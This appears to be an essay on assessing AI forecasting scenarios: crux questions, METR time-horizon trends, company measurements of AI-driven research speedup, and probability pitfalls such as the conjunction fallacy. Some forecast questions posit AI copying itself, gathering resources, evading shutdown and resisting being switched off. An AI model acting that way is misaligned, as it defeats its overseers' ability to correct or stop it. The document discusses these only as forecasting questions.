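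The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of them questions that would be settled by 2030. They turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions for forecasts that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was.

Rosenberg and colleagues then scored the questions by how much uncertainty each answer would be expected to remove. The score differs from a factor on the odds because it takes into account how likely each answer is. If someone has credence *p* in the catastrophe, their uncertainty is *H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is zero when they are certain and highest at 50 percent. Suppose they give a probability *q* to the answer yes, and would have credence *p*₁ after a yes and *p*₀ after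 a no. The value of the question is then

*H*(*p*) − [*q* *H*(*p*₁) + (1 − *q*) *H*(*p*₀)].

In one example, a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28 percent if it did and fall to 15.7 percent if it didn't. On average, learning the answer would remove about 2 percent of her uncertainty. The concerned group's best questions for 2030 are only about as informative.

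One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was close to this example. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade attempts to switch it off. A yes would raise the median sceptic's credence tenfold, to 1 percent, but that sceptic thought a yes had just a 1 percent chance of happening. The median concerned participant gave a yes a 25 percent chance, and would worry a little less after a no. For a typical pair, one from each group, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap by about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

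Otherwise, the groups had different cruxes. The concerned participants would learn most from whether leading AI alignment researchers became less worried, whether major powers went to war, and what METR found. The sceptics would learn most from whether superforecasters became more worried and whether a technology capable of causing extinction was on the way. For both groups, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people they already trusted had changed their minds. This may be reasonable, since those people would presumably have a good reason, but without knowing the reason, a group looking for assumptions to investigate gets little help from the question.

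Several popular topics had no value as cruxes. The median participant in each group would learn nothing from finding out whether American economic growth averaged at least 4 percent a year from 2023 to 2030, or whether the government required tests of AI systems before release. Some participants noted that growth had been that fast in the late 1990s without AI, and others didn't see what growth had to do with catastrophe. In some cases the problem was the wording. Both groups cared whether AI systems tend to seek power whatever their goals, but a question about published demonstrations of this scored zero. One participant thought the answer depended so much on who was judging that the forecast was nearly meaningless.

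A question can also score badly even if one of its possible answers would be alarming. The researchers call such answers red flags. For example, the median sceptic's credence would rise from 0.1 to 1.3 percent if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but the sceptics gave this only about a 0.2 percent chance. The scores are more useful for deciding what to research, and the red flags for drawing up a list of warnings.

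The 5 percent result is less discouraging than it looks. The researchers asked about one question at a time, and several surprising answers together might move people much further. The best question for each individual also did better than the best for the group, removing at least 5 percent of the uncertainty for half of the concerned participants and nearly 10 percent for half of the sceptics. With so few participants and mostly ten-minute forecasts, the exact ranking of the questions means little. People with such low credences are also unlikely to find a question that would often move them far. If a sceptic at 0.1 percent thought there was a 20 percent chance of soon being at 1 percent, that chance alone would justify a credence of 0.2 percent today.

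### Disagreements that no early observation settles

The two groups agreed more than you would expect from their headline numbers. In both groups, the median forecast was about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, including a collapse in human well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30 percent and the concerned group gave 40 percent. They mostly disagreed about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Very little that happens before 2030 could show which date is more accurate.

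The most informative question for the concerned group was the only one with a date after 2030, whether economic growth would exceed 15 percent in some year before 2070. The answer would remove about 9 percent of the median concerned participant's uncertainty, several times as much as the answer to any question for 2030. The question was almost uninformative for the sceptics. Questions with later dates can be more informative, but people have to wait longer for the answers.

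Other disagreements concern what counts as a good argument. Many sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on such arguments, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed similarly in their debate. Erdil was generally wary of arguments for wild conclusions, such as a thousandfold increase in humanity's energy use within 20 years. Kokotajlo thought wildness was a poor guide to truth, and said he wasn't sure how to make progress on this crux. When he asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 years after 2030 instead of 3 or 300, Erdil replied that his median was essentially the odds at which he would bet, based on intuition, so the group has no stated assumption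 to swap.

Such background beliefs also affect how people interpret events. Suppose the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a worried person may imagine an AI defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines something harmless that only technically counts. Each may be confident that the other will have to concede, and if the answer turns out to be yes, they could disagree more than before. To reduce this risk, the group can describe a harmless case and an alarming case in advance, and ask members what their credences would be if each happened.

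Scientists often fail to agree even when they can design an experiment to settle their dispute. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Some of the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. People comparing AI scenarios can also try to identify the conditions under which each view holds. For example, they might agree that slow experiments would hold back research on large models but not on small ones.

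A group that reaches a disagreement like this should record it beside the scenarios it affects, with each person's credence, and should not expect next year's news to resolve it. The group may not need to resolve it to agree on policy. One sceptic in the study thought that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance, because both risks were far too high to accept.

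## How to test whether an assumption is realistic

Nobody can check an assumption about 2028 against the outcome yet, so a group has to rely on indirect evidence. Each kind of evidence misleads in its own way, so it helps to test one assumption against every kind. A good candidate is the assumption that AI will soon speed up AI research several-fold, because Fast Research depends on it and Slow Spread assumes it is false.

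The first step is to replace "soon" and "several-fold" with numbers. In Fast Research, one company progresses six times as fast in 2028 as it did in 2026. But AI was already speeding up research in 2026. If it had doubled the pace by then, as METR estimates for one company, six times the 2026 pace would be twelve times the pace before AI sped it up. A clearer version of the claim is that by the end of 2028, at least one leading company's models will improve five times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI.

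Testing an assumption about the speed of progress also requires a unit of progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing as the last one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress is then five times as fast if effective compute grows as much in one year as it used to in five.

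### Extrapolated trends

A trend shows what will happen if the forces behind it keep working, and a forecaster can extend it without knowing what those forces are. The best-known trend in AI is the growth of the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks by November 2026. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

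If the trend continues, AI will complete tasks that take a person about 21 months of full-time work by the end of 2028. But this result depends heavily on where the trend line starts. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 131 days for models since 2023, but every 196 days over the whole period. At the slower rate, the figure for the end of 2028 would be only about two and a half months.

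It also helps to know why a trend changed. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, noted that growth in time horizons had sped up from about threefold per year before 2024 to tenfold per year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizeable share of computing spending. Growth was still tenfold per year in November 2026, so the slowdown would have to come by the end of 2027 for the prediction to hold.

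A total can start growing faster even if none of its parts does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and the combined growth rate rose because Anthropic's share of the total increased.

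Most of METR's tasks have answers a computer can check, which further limits the time horizon as evidence about research. METR has added some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a research direction is probably more like designing such tests than like debugging a program.

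Real work is also messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths implied by METR's trend with those that agents complete inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the trend's estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam acknowledges that some of the gap may come from requests that were impossible. A constant gap would matter less than it seems, since a factor of 33 is only five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. But Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026, and if that continues, the trend is a poor guide to what AI will do for researchers.

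### Past cases and the argument about delays

Past cases show how long comparable changes took, including unplanned delays. In the 2023 debate that Habryka organised, Cotra compared AI research to self-driving cars. Computer vision had seemed good enough for driving, except in rare or hostile situations, five to ten years before the cars started to become viable, and developers spent those years building bigger systems and tinkering. Cotra had also pictured, in 2021, the kind of AI products that arrived only in 2023.

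Kokotajlo agreed that products had come slowly, but thought much of the delay came from making them suitable for the general public. A company can use a clumsy AI for its own research much sooner. If that is right, self-driving cars are the wrong comparison, and so is the adoption of electricity in factories, which is evidence about how a technology spreads.

The same case can also support both sides. Cotra thought the roboticist Hans Moravec's predictions were holding up very well, because he had tied the arrival of interesting AI to the growth of computing. Erdil didn't think they were holding up very well. As Erdil understood it, Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain around 2010. If it happened in 2037, close to Cotra's median, it would have taken about twice as long as Moravec expected.

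They also disagreed about how to allow for delays in general. Erdil thought that Kokotajlo's forecast left little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Kokotajlo answered that the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long plans will take, applies to imagined sequences of steps and not to extrapolated trends. Nobody, he said, halves the slope of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, because plans tend to slip. Cotra and Erdil would stretch the whole timetable. Cotra argued that when the choice is between four years and longer, almost any uncertainty favours longer, because there is so little room for something to take less than four.

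Kokotajlo is right about the trend itself. The past trend in the time horizon already reflects failed training runs and late chip deliveries, so a forecaster who lengthens the doubling time to allow for them counts those delays twice. Anyone who had doubled METR's estimate of 196 days to be safe would have expected a doubling time of 13 months, when it was falling below four months.

But no trend leads all the way to the claim. Getting from a time horizon of many months to research that goes five times as fast requires imagining further steps. Companies must let AI choose experiments, the AI must choose well, and there must be enough chips to run them. The planning fallacy applies to all of these steps. Kokotajlo admitted he had made this mistake before, when he assumed that at least one company would eagerly take the fastest route to AGI. He thought the error had put his forecast off by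 a few years, not that it had doubled the difficulty of the problem.

Stretching a scenario's whole timeline also has a weakness, because nobody knows how far to stretch it. Cotra and Erdil both allowed for unexpected delays, and their median estimates were still decades apart. It seems best to leave a measured trend unchanged and add a delay to each imagined step that follows it, so that others can challenge each delay separately.

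### Measurements inside the companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI already does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. The agents completed 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

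Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

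| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI completes half the time (METR) | About 1 hour, March 2025 | Up to 27 hours, November 2026 | Most work whose quality is hard to score |
| Two-to-four-hour research tasks completed unaided (OpenAI) | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 | Work that researchers don't hand to agents |
| Research and development led by Claude (Anthropic) | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Whether the work gets done any sooner |

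These increases are steep, but none of them measures how much overall progress has sped up. If AI did 26 percent of a company's research instantly and the rest took as long as before, a 100-day project would take 74 days, so the company would work 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work. It could also be lower, because people have to check what the AI did, the project may have been waiting for an experiment anyway, and some of the AI's work may be things nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. OpenAI's earlier post of the same name, from September 2026, warns that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures.

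The measured share of automated work depends on what counts as automated. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI late should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. By August, Anthropic had passed that threshold if work done jointly by people and AI counts, but was only about halfway there if the AI has to lead the work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring the claim itself. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is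 Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that progress was 1.9 times as fast on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, though other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

This is good evidence that research at one company has sped up, and weaker evidence of how much. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. A doubling is also far from the five-fold speed-up in the claim, and a group needs a model to judge whether one will lead to the other.

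### Causal models

A causal model states how one quantity affects another, so it can connect a measurement to a claim. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were producing eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time on coding, and code output has risen by a factor *M*, a standard economic model gives the increase in a researcher's output as

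*U* = *M*^*β*.

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, *U* is about 2.8. Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a suggestion by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that, if computing power stays the same, the pace of research is roughly proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power 0.55. Raising 2.8 to that power gives about 1.8, so eight times as much code would less than double the pace of research.

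The model makes it easy to see which inputs matter. For example, AI may write longer code for the same job, and an early trial suggested the code was about 1.8 times as long. Adjusting for this would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and, in a version of the model that treats routine and critical code separately, lower *U* to about 2. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

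*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's estimate of a doubling in the pace of AI progress to how much faster researchers would have to work to cause it. Part of progress comes from bigger training runs, which faster researchers don't enlarge, so algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widened this range to 2 to 3 because the doubling is uncertain. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10. This is equivalent to every researcher doing ten days' work each day, which would help much more than hiring ten times as many people.

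For a five-fold speed-up, Greenblatt's exponent implies that researchers would have to work about 19 times as fast. On Cotra's assumptions, algorithms would have to improve 7 to 9 times as fast, and researchers would have to work 49 to 81 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The estimates differ mainly because Cotra treats the growth of training runs separately. Both speed-ups are very large for human researchers with assistants, so the claim probably requires AI to do nearly all of the research by itself. Cotra thinks this could come quickly, because each better model speeds up the work on the next. Slow Spread could accept the whole calculation and reply that labour and computing don't matter equally, and that scarce chips limit the speed of progress.

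### The curve behind AI 2027

A model can also hide a strong assumption in its machinery. The AI Futures Project supported the dates in *AI 2027* with a model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. One of its methods extended METR's time horizon and gave a large part of the weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, all the later ones together take only 9*T*, because

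*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*.

If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, no matter how short it was at the start. The table shows how many months it would take to reach a horizon of one working month. The five-month doubling is a round number for illustration, not the team's estimate.

| Horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
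|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 months | 27 months |
| 1 minute | 66 months | 38 months |
| 1 second | 96 months | 43 months |

If today's AI can manage only a second's work instead of an hour's, the forecast changes by almost five years on the ordinary exponential curve, but by only 16 months on the superexponential curve. The choice of curve therefore largely determines the forecast, and the data have little effect. The blogger titotal made this point in a long critique in June 2025, and also argued that the superexponential curve fitted METR's earlier data badly and that the team had circulated a chart with a curve its model didn't use. titotal didn't object to rough models, only to people treating this one as rigorous research.

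Eli Lifland replied for the team and corrected several of the errors, but still defended a curve that bends upwards. Lifland argued that an AI that can do a one-year project has probably learned most of what it needs for a two-year project, whereas going from one hour to two may require new skills. And if an AI ever matches people on tasks of any length, its horizon will be infinite, so the curve must bend upwards at some point.

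Lifland's argument is reasonable support for some upward bend, but not for 10 percent or for a bend that starts now. Doubling times have since become shorter, which fits the argument, but a single change around 2024, when companies began to use much more reinforcement learning, would have the same effect.

In December 2025 the team published a replacement, the AI Futures Model, which represents researchers, computing for experiments and the AI's skill at choosing experiments as separate inputs. It still extrapolates the time horizon to estimate when AI will automate coding. Its date was later than the old model's, mainly because it assumed AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR's estimate of a doubling is a reason to re-examine that assumption. A METR researcher has also published a simplified version, according to METR's progress report for February 2026.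 If a simple model and a complicated one give similar dates, the extra detail probably matters less than the few inputs they share.

### Expert comment and war games

Experts, especially those at AI companies, may know things that published data doesn't include. In 2023 Kokotajlo, who was on a team improving OpenAI's models, thought the team could work about ten times as fast with an AI that did a remote engineer's job at ten times human speed. Cotra doubted that a system that merely looked like such an engineer would achieve this, and expected that fitting it into people's work would take a long time. The systems of 2026 write nearly all of Anthropic's code, but METR estimates only a twofold speedup, which so far fits Cotra's view better. This isn't a full test, because these systems still lack much of a good engineer's judgment.

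Outside experts have instead underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them personally. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a trial in early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since, but that doesn't make people's estimates of their own speed more reliable. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate of four times their normal output, and informal reports by November put it at about twelve times. In a review in May, METR (2026) concluded that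 an earlier staff survey provided little information about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the company had framed the questions. It is more useful to ask experts what they have seen, such as a successful experiment that AI chose, than to ask them for a number.

War games are the weakest evidence for this claim, since the AI Futures Project's games take AI's skill at programming as a premise. A game can still reveal a reason research might not speed up. For example, the player who runs the company might move chips from experiments to paying customers, or a government might take control of the project. The group would then need other evidence that real executives or officials would do the same.

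### A checklist for one assumption

- **State the claim with a number and a date.** Name the baseline and the cause as well. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when AI is plausibly the reason. Even so, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.
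- **Name the evidence and its kind.** For a five-fold speed-up by the end of 2028, there is one direct estimate of a doubling, from one company, and the rest of the case consists of trends and models. Two articles about the same METR report count as one piece of evidence.
- **Say what would count against it.** If AI leads most of the research at several companies by the end of 2027, and their models still improve only about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, the claim is in trouble. Its supporters should agree to this now, while they still expect something else.
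- **Separate "I cannot see how" from "there is evidence against".** Someone who can't imagine an AI choosing good research directions has reported a limit of their own imagination, which is worth a little, especially if they know the field. METR's finding that none of the tests designed by AI were useful is evidence against the claim, though only about the models of 2026.

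## How to judge whole scenarios from their parts

Once a group has tested the assumptions one at a time, it still has to decide which whole scenario is more realistic. Averaging the results doesn't work, because a scenario comes true only if every one of its assumptions does. If a scenario consists of assumptions A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, its probability is

P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × …

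where the upright bar means "given". Five factors of 0.8 multiply to 0.33, and ten to 0.11, so a scenario made entirely of likely steps is often unlikely as a whole.

Each factor is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. Someone might put the chance of superintelligence by the middle of 2029 at 10 percent, but at 60 percent if research at one company has already gone six times as fast for a year. The product for Fast Research should use 60 percent, because the earlier factors already cover the doubt about whether research will speed up.

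A low product of probabilities is no reason to reject a scenario, since every detailed scenario has one, including whichever turns out closest to the truth. When Sun raised this problem in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo replied that he still expected many broad similarities between *AI 2027* and what happens. A group can judge that kind of claim by comparing scenarios, which is easier than working out how likely each is.

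### Comparing only the differences

Two scenarios usually have many assumptions in common. Let S stand for everything they share, A for what only the first assumes, and B for what only the second assumes. Then

P(S and A) / P(S and B) = [P(S) × P(A | S)] / [P(S) × P(B | S)] = P(A | S) / P(B | S).

The shared part cancels, so the group needs only the probabilities of A and B in a world where S is true.

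For Fast Research and Slow Spread, S could be that AI does most of the research at one or more leading companies by the end of 2028, and that no war or treaty stops the work. A is that progress then becomes at least three times as fast as in 2026, and B is that it stays below one and a half times. Suppose two readers give these probabilities:

| | Reader who finds S plausible | Reader who doubts S |
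|---|---|---|
| S | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| A, given S | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B, given S | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fast Research (S and A) | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Slow Spread (S and B) | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| Fast Research divided by Slow Spread | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first reader thinks each scenario six times as likely as the second reader does, yet both think Fast Research is 0.4 times as likely as Slow Spread. They can agree on this without settling when AI will take over research. (A and B don't add up to 1, because progress could also end up between one and a half and three times as fast.)

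Assumptions about what happens after the scenarios diverge may not cancel, even if both scenarios make them. Both of these scenarios assume that most offices in 2029 look much as they did in 2027. If that has a 90 percent chance when research hardly speeds up, but only a 60 percent chance when it goes three times as fast, it counts against Fast Research, and the ratio falls from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.6/0.9, or about 0.27. A group can therefore cross out whatever both scenarios assume before they diverge, but it should ask how likely each later assumption is on either path.

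### Matching the level of detail

The comparison also goes wrong if one scenario is more detailed than the other. Suppose Fast Research adds that the government learns the full extent of the change in 2030, and everyone gives this a 50 percent chance if the rest of the scenario is true. This halves the probability of Fast Research, making it only 0.2 times as likely as Slow Spread, although nobody has learned anything about research. If realism meant probability alone, authors would do best to write scenarios so vague that they could hardly be wrong.

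Narrow numbers make a scenario less likely, just as extra events do. Fast Research originally said that progress would be about six times as fast, while Slow Spread said only that its speed would hardly change. Many people who expect a large speed-up would think a factor of about six unlikely, so the example above uses "at least three times" instead.

The group can fix this in the table of dimensions. The possible answers in each column can be ranges that don't overlap and together cover everything, such as below 1.5, from 1.5 to 3, and above 3. If a scenario has no answer in a column, its author can supply one, or the group can leave that column out for both scenarios. Omitting a column allows any answer, so a scenario that doesn't name the next president is compatible with every candidate. The group should do this before anyone gives a number, or people will be tempted to remove the details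 that count against their own scenario.

The short versions are only for weighing, and the group should keep the long ones for everything else.

### Why detail persuades

Adding detail to a scenario can't make it more probable, but often makes it seem so. Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They tested for it among 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations.

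The table shows the average estimates from this and two similar comparisons. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. A sample of 245 Canadian students got the flood question, and the forecasters got the oil question.

| Event in 1983 | Estimate for the event alone | Detail added | Estimate with the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
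| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Californian earthquake causes it | 3.1% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

The forecasters thus thought an invasion and a breakdown in relations together were more than three times as likely as a breakdown in relations. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely the effect is if the cause happens. That probability is high, and it raises their estimate for both events together.

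No forecaster saw both versions. Those who read about Poland might have learned of a route to a breakdown that the others had overlooked, in which case their higher estimate was sensible and the other group's was too low. But people make the same mistake when they see both statements. In another of the experiments, 115 students read that a health survey had included a Mr. F, chosen at random from adult men in British Columbia. They were asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent chose the second statement. When that statement instead said that an unrelated Mr. G was over 55, only 29 percent of a different group chose it, so the link between age and heart attacks seems to cause much of the problem.

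Scenario writers often provide such links. An account in which research stays slow because a chip shortage delays experiments sounds more convincing than one in which research simply stays slow. The explanation may give readers a good reason to raise their estimate, but then they should also raise their estimate of slow research from any cause. Readers can check their estimate for a detailed scenario by removing the explanation and estimating again. If the second estimate is lower, at least one of the two is wrong, because the scenario without the explanation includes every case covered by the detailed one.

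People follow the logic better in some settings than in others. In a version using a die with four green and two red faces, the researchers showed 88 students two arguments about which of two sequences was the better bet, and 76 percent chose the correct argument. A similar argument was much less convincing when it was about a story describing a person. A group comparing two scenarios might therefore do better to write down a payoff and ask which scenario its members would bet on than to ask which is more realistic.

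### Lists of possibilities and totals above 100 percent

People also change their estimates when someone describes the same event as a list of ways it could happen. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Death due to an accident" covers the same deaths as "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident", but the longer description tends to get a higher estimate. They call listing the possibilities in this way "unpacking". Unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

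A chair who asks for the probability that AI progress stalls by 2031 will probably get a lower answer than one who asks for the probability that it stalls by then because of a war over chips, a collapse in investment, strict regulation or anything else. The list may remind people of a real possibility they had forgotten. But if the believers in Fast Research have listed five ways progress could speed up, and nobody has listed the ways it could stall, the estimates will partly reflect who wrote the lists. Both outcomes therefore need to be broken down into causes in about the same detail.

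When people estimate the probabilities of two competing possibilities, their estimates tend to add up to 100 percent, but with more than two possibilities the total is usually higher. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reports a particularly large excess in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had experts on politics and economics work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy, using methods that consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the different outcomes added up to roughly 100 percent before the exercise, but afterwards the average total for Canada was 158 percent. The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen.

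Tetlock's best forecasters were usually "foxes", who are self-critical and draw on many ideas, rather than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory. But foxes who specialised in the topic suffered most from the scenario exercise, because they were open-minded and took every branch seriously, while hedgehogs dismissed the odd ones. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, LeCompte adds that more detail increased the excess, and that scenarios of change gained more than scenarios in which things stayed the same. LeCompte says there is limited evidence that such exercises reduce accuracy.

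This is a problem for anyone who wants thoughtful specialists to write detailed scenarios about AI. In the baseball experiment, explaining a second plausible winner reduced the bias. But participants explained at most two winners, while Tetlock's experts explored many increasingly specific branches.

Dividing every probability by the total makes them add up to 100 percent, but it can leave the proportions wrong. Suppose someone gives three scenarios 70, 50 and 38 percent, which add up to 158. Dividing by 1.58 turns them into 44, 32 and 24 percent. If the exercise inflated the probability of the scenario with the most change more than the others, that scenario still gets too large a share. When Tetlock's experts saw their error, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original probabilities, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had formed during the exercise.

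In the one-day exercise, participants first give their credences after writing a scenario and reading several others, which may already have distorted their judgment. Collecting another set before the writing starts would take only five minutes, and the group can't know which set is better without having both. If someone's probability for a sudden takeoff doubles during the day, the group can ask what they learned. "I hadn't thought about how a company could hide it" is a reason for the change, while "it seems more real now" probably isn't.

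Comparing scenarios in pairs also helps, since people's probabilities for two options tend to add up to 100 percent. Each person can imagine that only two scenarios are possible and divide 100 points between them. Comparing several pairs then shows whether the person's answers are consistent. Suppose that in a third scenario, Halt, governments stop large training runs in 2028. If Fast Research is 0.4 times as likely as Slow Spread, and Slow Spread is twice as likely as Halt, then Fast Research must be 0.8 times as likely as Halt. The reader in the first column of the table above, who gave Fast Research 6 percent and Slow Spread 15 percent, would have to give Halt 7.5 percent. That leaves 71.5 percent for futures that match none of the three, so even the most likely of them may be a poor guide to what will happen.

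### Steps that depend on each other

People who know about the conjunction fallacy can make the opposite mistake. They estimate the probability of each step on its own, multiply the probabilities and conclude that the scenario is practically impossible. Multiplying them this way is correct only if the steps are independent, and the steps of an AI scenario often share causes.

Suppose a scenario has five steps, all of which depend largely on whether AI becomes good at choosing experiments. There is a 50 percent chance that it does, and then each step has a 90 percent chance of happening. If it doesn't, each step has a 10 percent chance. Taken alone, every step has a probability of 50 percent, and multiplying five of these gives about 3 percent. But the actual probability of all five is

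0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30,

which is nearly ten times as high. The first few steps would show that AI is probably good at choosing experiments, and anyone who keeps using 50 percent for the later steps ignores this.

Steps can also make each other less likely. If research speeds up visibly, governments have more reason to intervene, so a scenario that needs both a dramatic speed-up and no intervention is less likely than the product of their separate probabilities. If five steps each have a probability of 0.8 on their own, the probability that all five happen can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. It is 0.8 if they always happen together, and 0 if each fails in a different fifth of cases. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.33, which is correct if the steps are independent, or if each 0.8 is instead the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have happened.

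Cross-impact analysis is a way to collect judgments about such connections. It breaks an issue into contributing events, and experts judge how likely these are and how they affect one another (Koessler and Schuett, 2023). *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, their review of methods from other industries, encourages AI companies to use it but more strongly recommends the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and combining experts' forecasts. The work in cross-impact analysis grows quickly with the number of events. Asking how each of five events affects the others takes 20 questions, and ten events take 90. For a single scenario, it is simpler to go through the steps in order and ask, "If everything so far has happened, how likely is this?" That takes one question per step, although people have to keep more of the story in mind with each one.

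### Other routes to the same outcome

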